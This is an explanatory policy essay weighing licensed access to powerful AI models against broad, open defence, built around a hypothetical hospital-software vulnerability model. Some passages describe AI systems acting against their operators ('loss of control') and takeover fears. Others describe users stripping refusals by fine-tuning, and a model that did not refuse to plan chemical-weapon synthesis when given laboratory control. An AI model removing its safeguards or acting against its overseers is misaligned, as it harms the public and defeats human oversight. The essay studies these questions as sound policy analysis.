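# Broad defence or licensed access: the dispute over how to manage AI misuse

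## Two ways to manage AI misuse

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as fraud, a break-in to a computer network or, at worst, the release of an engineered pathogen. People who agree that misuse will get more dangerous as AI models improve still disagree about how to manage it. Some would restrict the most capable models to institutions vetted by an authority. Others would give as many people as possible access to the models, or at least to the means of defence, and deal with harm as it appears.

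In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model that reads the software hospitals use for patient records and drug pumps, finds flaws that would let an intruder in, and writes programs to exploit them. Many hospitals share these flaws, and nobody has fixed them yet. The model's output could help the software's maker repair the flaws or help an extortion gang attack the hospitals. A tool or piece of knowledge that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is called "dual use". The company can't simply remove the harmful capability, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it.

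Someone who favours restriction would keep the model on the company's servers. The company would give the software's makers and the hospitals' security teams access, log their requests, and give everybody else a version that refuses such requests. With luck, the hospitals would install the repairs before a gang obtained a comparable model.

Supporters of broad defence would object that the list leaves out people who could help. The contractor who maintains a rural clinic's ten-year-old version of the software has no access, and neither does the student who might have spotted a flaw that none of the approved teams was looking for. Meanwhile, the gang may steal the model or wait for a rival company to publish one as good. Supporters would therefore let everyone hunt for flaws at once. But the gang can then start on the first day, and a hospital may need months to install a repair.

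The hospital is made up, but models have recently become better at finding software vulnerabilities. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, an essay of June 2026, Asawa and Gonzalez count this improvement among the valid grounds for worry about new models. They also describe two camps that have drifted far apart. One thinks the most capable models are too dangerous to spread. The other considers this "fearmongering", sincere or not, and fears above all that a few companies will end up controlling the technology. The dispute is about both misuse and power, which is one reason it is so hard to settle with evidence about misuse alone.

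### From closed models to open weights

Under hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers and users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can monitor requests, refuse them or cut users off. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter the model.

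Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. Copies circulate indefinitely, and users can remove the built-in refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. This takes little money or effort. Legal terms are a poor replacement for technical control. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. Open weights also fall short of open source in the traditional sense. Developers who call a model "open" often withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

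Several policies lie between keeping a model inside the company and letting anyone download it. For the hospital model, they would work roughly as follows.

| Policy | Who could search hospital software for flaws | What the developer could still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The developer's own staff | Anything, since nobody outside has the model |
| Trusted access | Vetted outsiders, such as software makers and hospital security teams | Monitor them and withdraw access |
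| Head start for defenders | Vetted defenders now, the public after a set period | Lengthen the period, as long as it has not yet ended |
| Hosted access for all | Anyone with an account, as far as the model's refusals allow | Monitor, refuse, close accounts |
| Unrestricted open weights | Anyone with the hardware, with or without the refusals | Publish warnings or repairs, but not recall the model |

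Trusted access is any arrangement that gives a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to vetted users. A company can also host a more cautious version for the public.

The table is a simplification. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), treated openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. A developer can be open about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, goals or the capabilities of its systems, and the effects differ. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good for both present and future generations, but he was much less sure about source code and science. A company could therefore publish everything it knows about making the hospital model refuse bad requests and still keep the weights private.

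Özcan and colleagues would base how openly each model is released on an assessment of its risks, and would open the weights only where there is credible evidence that those risks are manageable. They also found no common standard for such decisions, so one developer can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a comparable one.

That gap is the usual reason for wanting a rule that binds everyone. Licensing is such a rule. It requires actors to get permission from an authority before they develop, release or use a model above some threshold. A company can set up trusted access on its own, for its own model, whereas a licence requirement also covers competitors who think the worry is overblown. Many of these measures aim at "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear policy that here means stopping a capability from spreading beyond those who already have it.

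### Who builds, who uses, who prepares

Arguments about access involve at least three questions, which people often treat as one: who may build a model, who may use it, and who must prepare for its misuse. In the hospital case, the company may or may not need permission to train the model. Once the model exists, somebody has to decide whether the contractor and the student can use it. Whatever the answers, the hospitals have to get their systems repaired and their staff ready for an attack.

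A government can set rules for training a model separately from rules for using it. It could leave training unrestricted and license only the use of the finished model, or it could license training and require the builder to serve anyone who asks. Neither policy would get hospitals to install software fixes.

Preparation builds resilience, which is society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, whatever its source. For a hospital, this includes tested backups and a way to treat patients when the computers are down, neither of which requires a copy of the model's weights. Ecosystem defence is a more specific idea that relies on many independent defenders, with wide access to capable tools, to find and counter misuse. Supporters of ecosystem defence therefore have a reason to want models widely available, which supporters of resilience do not necessarily share.

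*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, shows the difference most clearly. Toner accepts that advanced models could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, and that a single attack could be catastrophic, but she rejects indefinite nonproliferation as both ineffective and damaging to freedom. She proposes instead to use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. During that time, infrastructure operators could rework their security, software makers could build the best models into defensive products, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring.

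Toner's argument does not commit her to open weights. She values the current practice of keeping the newest models private while openly available equivalents follow months or years later, and writes that if such friction counts as nonproliferation, she is in favour of it. She is also impatient with open-source advocates who argue that restriction would fail but do not say how else to protect the hospital.

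Asawa and Gonzalez separate the questions in another way, by keeping trusted access but changing the gatekeeper. They want public-interest institutions that can do research at the frontier, with lasting support from government, industry and philanthropy. These institutions might get secure access to the inner workings of unreleased models, under governance standards that the companies do not control.

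### The 2015 interview and what followed

Sam Altman and Elon Musk made an early and influential case for putting AI in many people's hands in December 2015, when they announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and gave an interview to the technology journalist Steven Levy. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, quotes the interview at length.

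When Levy asked how the project had come about, Musk said there were two schools of thought, one wanting many AIs and the other a small number. He thought "probably many is good", especially if each AI extended the will of an individual person. Altman said the technology should empower individuals and be freely available to everyone. He contrasted this with one entity a million times more powerful than any human. Levy then asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, but said it would be open source and usable by everyone, whereas otherwise only Google, say, might have it. The group would share whatever it developed, but people who adapted its work would not have to share their versions.

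Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil. Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated a good deal. Altman replied that, just as most humans are good and their collective force contains the bad ones, many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He thought this far better than having a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract that AI if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. In another passage, which Bostrom (2017) quotes, Musk said "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was to "empower as many people as possible" to have it.

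This argument is appealing but has some large gaps. Even if good people outnumber attackers, they need tools that match the attackers', and somebody has to use them in time. A thousand well-meaning owners of the hospital model cannot protect a clinic that never installs the repair. Altman's sharing rule also gives Dr. Evil a slight advantage, since he can take everyone else's work and keep his own improvements secret. The fear of one all-powerful AI is not in itself a reason for open weights, because having several rival companies sell hosted access would partly address it.

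The founders' commitment to openness had limits. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the exchange from the court record of Musk's suit against Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the essay for Musk and concluded that it would make sense for the company to become "less open" as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied only "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the emails to argue that "open" had always meant sharing the benefits of AI and did not oblige it to give away the technology.

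In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated text, but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages, and the largest that November. In July 2023 a white paper proposed standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. Jeremy Howard (2023) replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that governments should regulate the use of models but not their development. By June 2026, according to Asawa and Gonzalez, the US government was restricting the deployment of models in the class of Anthropic's Mythos, even with safeguards.

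### Misuse and loss of control

Altman's answer to Levy did not distinguish between two disasters: misuse, in which Dr. Evil gets the most powerful AI and uses it, and loss of control, in which the AI itself "goes off the rails" and acts against its operators' wishes. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), classes loss of control as a malfunction and puts malicious use in a separate category.

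The distinction matters because Altman's mechanism depends on human intentions. The gang wants the hospital's computers to fail, nearly everyone else wants them to work, and each side's AI does as its owner asks. If the AIs disobey, it no longer helps that most owners are good. Bostrom argued that a large number of AIs might not stay under human control, and noted that the existence of many competing humans did little to help other hominid species. AIs built from the same template might also share the same flaw. Openness could make this more likely, since more laboratories would build on the same code.

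He also worried about haste. Suppose a method of control needs six months of extra work after the rest of a system is finished. A developer with a long lead has time for this work, but one with many close rivals may lose the lead to somebody less careful. Openness tends to produce close rivals, so this would count against sharing even if every user were benign.

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander made a similar point by imagining a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the AI. Alexander wrote that a villain with real control over a superintelligent AI would be cause for celebration, because it would mean that somebody had solved the harder problem of controlling one. But his objection depends heavily on a sudden jump from modest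 to superhuman ability. He conceded that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense if progress is gradual and control is easy. So he largely leaves the argument about misuse unchallenged, but claims that misuse should not have been the main worry.

Loss of control is also a problem for user vetting. A background check can keep the extortion gang away from the hospital model, but it can't stop a model from misbehaving when an honest security team uses it. That risk depends mainly on who builds the model and how carefully.

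Toner limits her case for this reason. Societies have long experience of new technologies that give powerful tools to people who misuse them, and they have usually coped by adapting. They have no experience with machines more capable than people, and she is much less hopeful that they could adapt to those. She also suspects that advocates of nonproliferation mix up the two worries in public for tactical reasons. When she presses them, many turn out to fear an AI takeover at least as much as misuse, and to want open releases delayed by only a year or two. She thinks they talk about hackers and bioterrorists because that sounds more respectable. Their listeners then hear a demand for permanent and invasive controls, and oppose it.

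## The argument for limiting powerful models to licensed actors

The case for restriction can rest on misuse alone. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI models will make it much easier to cause mass harm.
2. A few people will attempt it.
3. A single success may be intolerable.
4. Defenders cannot rely on being ready in time.
5. Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.
6. Therefore an authority must limit access to such models, by licensing or vetting the people and companies who get it.

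It is possible to accept a good deal of this list and still reject the conclusion, as Toner does.

### Easier harm, and the few who would attempt it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates the danger with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise, but it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. A similar group with a capable AI model might get step-by-step help with designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading it. When the paper was written, some leading models without bioweapons safeguards already outscored experts on a number of virology tests.

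However, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, object in a 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that a test score is not a weapon. An attacker still has to obtain materials and specialised equipment, and needs practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Some of the information is also easy to find without AI. For that reason, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that Howard set out to rebut, would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it.

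Supporters of restriction can reply that a model may be dangerous without removing every obstacle to an attack, and that it may also help with the practical ones. Anderljung and colleagues describe an early experiment in which researchers gave a language model internet access and remote control of an automated laboratory. In some cases the model did not refuse to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. That is still some way from a working attack. The premise that a model would help an attacker is plausible for some models and false for others, so each model needs separate testing.

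In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one mainly by luck, since they have not been especially careful and cannot undo an invention.

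Bostrom's main example is a different history of the atomic bomb, which he calls "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would be enough. Szilard then cannot explain the danger to other physicists without giving away the secret. The government can close the physics departments, but the students it sends home will wonder why, and some will guess right. It can confiscate glass, but glass is everywhere. Before long people are blowing up cities out of hatred or delusion, for ransom, or to see what happens.

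Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million and that no punishment would deter them. Such people hardly ever achieve anything on this scale, but Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so they seem to have lacked the means more than the will.

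Reducing the number of would-be attackers would not help much either. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether devastation would take one attacker or ten thousand, and halving the pool helps only if the number needed falls between the new size and the old one.

Whether a single successful attack is intolerable depends on what the attacker can do. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who work for a year and make one bulky atomic bomb of a few kilotons. That would be horrifying, but most cities would probably survive in a world where it was possible. He then imagines the same team spending the year making a biological agent that kills billions after one release. In that world, he thinks, civilisation would probably last only a few years. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death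 of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Most misuse of AI, including fraud and even extortion attacks on hospitals, falls far below that threshold. So this premise supports restricting a much narrower class of models than advocates of restriction sometimes have in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They would spread a dual-use tool widely if it favours defenders, and limit access to it if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophe. If it favours attackers but the harm would stay local, they call the choice debatable.

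This is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may be good at both virology and hospital software. A provider of hosted access can refuse requests about virology and still answer those about hospital software, but a developer who publishes the weights releases both abilities.

### Late defences and permanent releases

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defenders can keep up in either biology or critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. Power grids and water systems are subject to "patch lag", the authors' term for delays in repairing software flaws. The operator may be unable to stop the system to install a repair, the software's maker may have gone out of business, or other equipment may depend on the old version. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and some stay open for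 years or decades.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that society has faced a similar situation before. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed human experts for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. In biology, governments could act now on the steps that come after someone has the information, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

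This is a good answer to the claim that attackers must always win, but the premise is about time. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the earlier transition was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines, and schools and hospitals are still poorly defended. A society that can get through a few bad years of computer worms might not get through a few years of engineered pandemics. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much more resilient. The premise is therefore weak for browsers, stronger for rural clinics and strongest for pathogens.

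The least disputed point on the list is that nobody can recall weights once they are published. The usual objection is that this matters less than it seems, because weights also leak when a developer tries to control them, and because rivals soon build equivalents. Anderljung and colleagues give an example that supports the first reason. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

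The best reply is that a delay can be valuable even when it is certain to end. Security researchers who find a flaw often keep it secret until the software's maker has had time to fix it, although they know that somebody else may find it too. Anderljung and colleagues similarly want developers to withhold potentially dangerous models from open release until they can show that release is safe. However, this argument supports only a temporary restriction, and only if defenders use the time.

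### The step to limited access

The premises so far only describe a danger. For an authority to be justified in limiting access, the limits must also keep dangerous people away from the models for long enough to matter, and do less harm than they prevent.

Howard denies both. He expects people to get hold of restricted models through bribery, blackmail and theft. A large company or a government could also train its own for about $100 million, on his 2023 figures. The law-abiding public would be left with a limited version.

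Restricting access could keep powerful models from a cult like Aum Shinrikyo even if it failed to keep them from the Chinese government. Hendrycks and colleagues regard security that would stop a superpower as implausible and do not ask for it. They want to keep the models from terrorists, whom they consider far more likely than states to create bioweapons, and from insiders who might leak the models on principle. Restriction would fail against both cults and states if the models became cheap to copy or rebuild.

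### What the main proposals ask for

Anderljung and colleagues would regulate "frontier" models, which they define as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition includes models that only "could" have such abilities because these may appear without warning and escape the developer's tests. Users also keep finding ways around safeguards, and models spread. Rules that applied only to hospitals or power companies would miss criminals, so Anderljung and colleagues would regulate developers first.

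They want governments and outside experts to develop safety standards. They also want developers to register and report what they are building, with audits and protection for whistleblowers. Compliance could begin with voluntary certification, but they doubt that this would be enough. They consider giving an authority the power to fine developers or, as the strictest option, requiring developers to hold a licence.

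A licence could cover wide deployment, much as a drug needs approval before sale. It could also cover development, since thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use unreleased models internally. American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens are precedents for licensing development. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its model's weights against theft and assess the risks before it starts training.

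How freely a developer could then release a model would depend on its assessed risk:

| Assessed risk | Example | Release |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | No extra limits |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature without producing new insights | Limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties, and close monitoring for perhaps a year |
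| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines and, without safeguards, could predict which pathogens would evade them | Identity checks, limits on fine-tuning, bans on some uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | None; the developer secures the model and considers deleting it |

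Anderljung and colleagues' proposal is more moderate than its critics tend to suggest. They thought licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other measures looked inadequate, and that it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also acknowledged that licensed companies could gain too much power, governments could abuse theirs, and industry could capture the regulator. Regulatory capture is a fair worry about a paper whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim.

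The scheme also depends on frontier models staying expensive to build. If millions of people could afford to make one, the authors would put more effort into regulating use and protecting society from the results. One simple way to decide which models to cover is to set a threshold for training computation, and they mention 10^26 operations. A developer can tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. But better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation every year, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it.

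Hendrycks and colleagues treat nonproliferation as one of three parts of their strategy, alongside deterrence between great powers and national competitiveness.

Compute security means knowing where the advanced AI chips are and keeping them from "rogue actors", by which Hendrycks and colleagues mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They compare the chips to enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where they should be. Firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, could also report the chip's location and disable it if somebody moved it across the wrong border. Hendrycks and colleagues believe an update could add this feature to existing chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives a less optimistic assessment, placing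 location tracking through chip hardware in its lowest category of readiness, for technologies that lack even a working prototype.

Information security means protecting weights and research ideas against theft and leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international agreement that nobody will publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

AI security covers the safeguards on models that the public can use, such as training them to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and checking customers' identities. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after verification and lose it after attempting misuse. Governments would have to test these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret.

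The paper suggests an alternative to licensing AI developers, arguing that good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. A developer would instead be presumed partly liable if somebody used its model to cause major harm, which would give it a reason to improve its safeguards beforehand. This proposal fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper's case. If even one successful attack is intolerable, a lawsuit afterwards does little to help, and a small developer could never pay for the damage from a pandemic.

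The two best-known proposals disagree about what needs a licence. Anderljung and colleagues would consider licensing developers, while Hendrycks and colleagues would license chip sales, vet some users and rely on the threat of lawsuits to deter developers from carelessness.

### The price of Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited power to stop crimes before they happen, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people have a wide variety of motives.

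He considers several solutions. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would have to work on practically everyone. Keeping dangerous knowledge secret is at best a stopgap, because others will rediscover it. The remaining option for general protection is extremely effective preventive policing, together with a world order that can make every state take part.

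To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI systems look for suspicious activity and pass it to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. The names are ironic, but Bostrom is serious about the cost, which he estimates at about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

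Bostrom does not recommend this in this paper. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He considers protection against black balls a substantial reason for surveillance and global governance, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is. He also gives reasons against them. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He does not say which side is stronger. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argued that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only in the narrow case where a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions.

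Bostrom's argument only partly supports licensing. In his "easy nukes" scenario, a licence is useless because everyone already has the ingredients. Licensing makes sense only while some step towards disaster remains hard. A powerful AI model is expensive to train but costs much less to run, so it starts out like enriched uranium and becomes more like the glass and batteries in his scenario once its weights are public. Someone who takes Bostrom seriously therefore has good reason to keep the weights of a model capable of catastrophe private, but no reason to think this will be enough for long.

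Bostrom also supports some targeted measures that closely resemble hosted access. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could offer DNA synthesis as a service instead of selling the machines to anyone. He thinks screening the staff of certain laboratories could reduce the risk in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, which would give others time to prepare more lasting measures.

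### Precaution and the two kinds of irreversibility

Advocates of restriction often argue that when the possible harm is enormous and the evidence uncertain, it is better to act too early than too late. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that uncertainty about the best form of regulation should not hold up immediate action. Bostrom adds that a system of control takes years to build, whereas there could be only days or even hours of warning before a dangerous discovery spreads.

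Howard thinks uncertainty should perhaps delay action. He cites the medical maxim "first, do no harm" and compares bad regulation to leaded petrol, which solved a real problem with engines but took decades to get rid of because it was profitable. He also believed there was time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. That forecast is hard to believe after three more years of progress.

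Howard still has a strong point without that forecast, because both sides can appeal to precaution. Published weights can't be recalled, but a control regime may also be very hard to dismantle. Officials who hold new powers will want to keep them, and licensed companies will defend a rule that keeps competitors out. Bostrom himself quotes a warning that a surveillance system, once in place, would be difficult to take down and too powerful a tool in the wrong hands.

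A licensing law is easier to reverse than the release of a model, however. The American government eventually abandoned most of its controls on encryption, but no government can retrieve a file from a million hard drives. A developer who holds back a model this year can still publish it next year, which seems a good reason to wait if the model could help to kill millions.

But this reasoning is weak for most models, because they are harmless enough that it doesn't matter if publication is permanent. Repealing a licensing regime also requires ordinary politics to still work. If the regime gave one company or government lasting dominance over everyone else, there might be nobody left who could repeal it.

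Barnett and colleagues show how far controls could go. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Their main concern is losing control of AI, so their aim is much broader than preventing misuse. Their list of possible measures includes tracking the activities of key researchers, banning some kinds of research on algorithms and monitoring consumer computers. They hope to exempt consumer computers unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little hardware. They also want governments to be able to lift any halt when it is safe.

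Proponents of licensing respond to fears of an oppressive regime by arguing that waiting would make it worse. If a government tries to regulate dangerous AI only after it has spread, it will need far more invasive measures, which may not work. They argue that limited oversight of a few large developers now could spare everyone intrusive monitoring at home later. This is a decent argument for early action if the early measures prevent the spread. If they only slow it, people may end up with both licensing and the invasive measures it was meant to avoid.

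### Howard's two cases

Howard also has an argument that seems to defeat licensing however powerful AI becomes. If AI progress reaches a limit, so that the technology is important but not overwhelming, licensing is unnecessary. It might let some companies capture a valuable market, which would be a shame but tolerable. If AI instead becomes by far the most powerful technology in history, the people with full access to the models, mostly inside a few companies, will have a huge advantage over everyone limited to a restricted service. They can alter the models, study how they work and use them to build better ones, so the gap will grow. Anyone who craves power will try to steal a model or take over an organisation that has one. Howard expects this to end in violence or subjugation, as great differences in power have before.

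The argument does not cover the cases in between. A model could enable a small group to cause a terrible epidemic without making its owner powerful enough to rule the world. The hospital model is a milder example, since it would be very useful to an extortion gang but would hardly make the company that built it more powerful than a state. In such cases, licensing might prevent serious harm, and the imbalance of power would be tolerable. The argument from misuse is mainly about these cases.

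Howard relies on liability to deal with the misuse of ordinary technology. Liability holds people responsible for the harm they do, which works fairly well against companies and many criminals but does nothing to stop somebody who is willing to die in an attack.

He could answer that the middle cases will not last. A law that a government passes for a moderately dangerous model will still be in force when an overwhelming one arrives, and by then the licensed companies will be very hard to dislodge. This is probably the best version of his argument, and it is a reason to give a licensing law an expiry date and combine it with strong competition policy. Anderljung and colleagues did ask for powers to act against abuses of market dominance and for government support for wide access to low-risk systems.

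Open release also may not solve Howard's second case. If a model is powerful enough to make its owner mightier than a state, publishing it gives that power to the apocalyptic residual as well. Howard is betting that the far more numerous well-meaning users could protect everybody. Equal access to the weights would not make people equally powerful, either. Hendrycks and colleagues expect power to depend on the number of AI chips as well as model quality, and a person with one graphics card cannot run nearly as many copies as a company with a data centre.

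### Where restriction stops

Kapoor and Narayanan approach the dispute from another direction, by asking how much justification a restriction needs. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" government action. Thompson did not define the word, so they did. In their view an intervention is more extraordinary the more it has of these features:

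- It is a response to harms that people anticipate, when nobody has yet demonstrated them.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the company that made a tool which somebody else misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

This is a matter of degree, and they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. But the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists. They consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention and American controls on chip exports a modest one.

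A licensing law would restrict the toolmaker, usually before any disaster, but it would not bypass normal government if a legislature passed it after public debate. An executive order that stopped a company from releasing a model because of what the model might do would also restrict the toolmaker before any disaster, and it would bypass normal government.

Supporters of licensing can fairly point out that restrictions on people who have done nothing wrong are common. Drug makers, banks and airlines all need permission to operate, although most of them never intend any harm. So the fact that licensing restricts innocent people is a weak objection on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan make a stronger one when they add that a general-purpose tool has many beneficial users, all of whom lose something when the government restricts it to stop a few.

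Kapoor and Narayanan also ask where restriction would end, and whether its supporters would ban open weights, require approval for every new model, or stop researchers from moving between countries. If supporters cannot say, the two expect demands for restriction to grow as AI improves. The same could happen with the next powerful digital technology, until the government had a permanent say over what people may build and publish. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that restriction is tempting partly because a president can impose it alone, whereas resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.

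The measures that Barnett and colleagues list make this worry plausible. But a more moderate supporter of licensing could answer it with a law drawn from existing proposals. The law would forbid publishing a model's weights only if tests showed that the model had catastrophic abilities, such as those of an expert virologist. It would require approval for release only in the highest risk categories and leave researchers free to move. It would stop covering an ability once people could easily get it elsewhere, since the model would then add little to the danger. It would also expire unless the legislature renewed it. Kapoor and Narayanan might still think this a poor use of effort, but they concede that limits on access might help in the short run.

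It is less clear whether such a supporter would keep to these limits after they failed. Suppose somebody leaks the virologist model, or a cheaper training method lets a small group build its own. A person who believes that even one successful attack is intolerable will then have a reason to monitor home computers, and after that to track the people who know how to train models. That belief makes the case for restriction strong, but it also makes it hard to stop at any particular point. To keep to their limits, supporters would have to admit that they would rather accept some risk of catastrophe than use such surveillance to prevent it.

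## The argument for defence by many independent actors

Jeremy Howard argues against licensing AI models and proposes sharing them and regulating what people do with them instead. He describes a model as a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers, and he compares a general-purpose model to other general-purpose tools, such as a computer or a pen. Nobody can build a computer that is unable to send a blackmail threat. In his view, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never help with a crime either, because anyone who has the weights can retrain it. A developer who wants that guarantee has to keep the model private and offer the public only a narrow service.

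Howard, much like Altman in 2015, bets that most people will use an open model to create and to protect. He also expects a large and varied public to notice threats that one company's staff would miss. He asks readers to imagine the world's best academics in computer security, bioweapons and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) studying AI safety with the strongest models and sharing their work. He thinks this would be much safer than leaving the job to a handful of people at a profit-making company. He compares this bet to the Enlightenment's gamble on giving everyone education and the vote, and blames resistance to such gambles partly on "elite panic" about ordinary people. His more recent example of a successful gamble is open-source software, which now runs most websites.

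The law would regulate AI at the point of use. Anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. Society would also protect the infrastructure directly. For example, if a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, somebody would have to secure every such printer. Howard reasons that an AI system can only exploit weak points it can identify, so defenders could use the same AI to list what needs protecting. He admits that securing every printer would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

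Kapoor and Narayanan make a more careful case against relying on the model's own safeguards in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model lacks. A thief might ask a model to read the social media profiles of a company's employees, pick out those who reveal a lot about themselves, and write each one a persuasive email. A marketing firm might make much the same requests. Only the thief's own code, which combines the steps, would show that they are part of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get passwords or other access. The model could not refuse the thief's requests without also refusing the marketing firm's.

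This works well for phishing but less well for a request to make a virus spread more easily, since hardly anyone outside a few laboratories has an innocent reason to ask. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that refusals put off casual attackers. So Howard is right that nobody can guarantee a model's safety, but imperfect safeguards may still give a provider a good deal of protection. Publishing the weights gives up most of that protection, so it is worthwhile only if the defenders who gain access prevent more harm than the attackers cause.

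### Why many defenders might win

Several different claims support Howard's bet, and some are much better than others.

The simplest argument for broad defence is that defenders outnumber attackers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a piece of hospital software has 100 flaws, and anyone who searches it for a month has a 1 per cent chance of finding each one. A lone attacker then has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 300 defenders each search for a month first and the hospitals install every repair, about five flaws remain, and the attacker's chance falls to about 5 per cent. With 1,000 defenders, almost certainly none remain.

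But 100 attackers who all searched for the five remaining flaws would almost certainly find one between them. The calculation also assumes that the defenders go first, that they search independently, and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, people tend to look in the same places, especially if they all use the same model. Most people who download a powerful model will use it for everyday tasks such as writing emails, and will never search hospital software for flaws. The number of well-meaning users who do search may be small.

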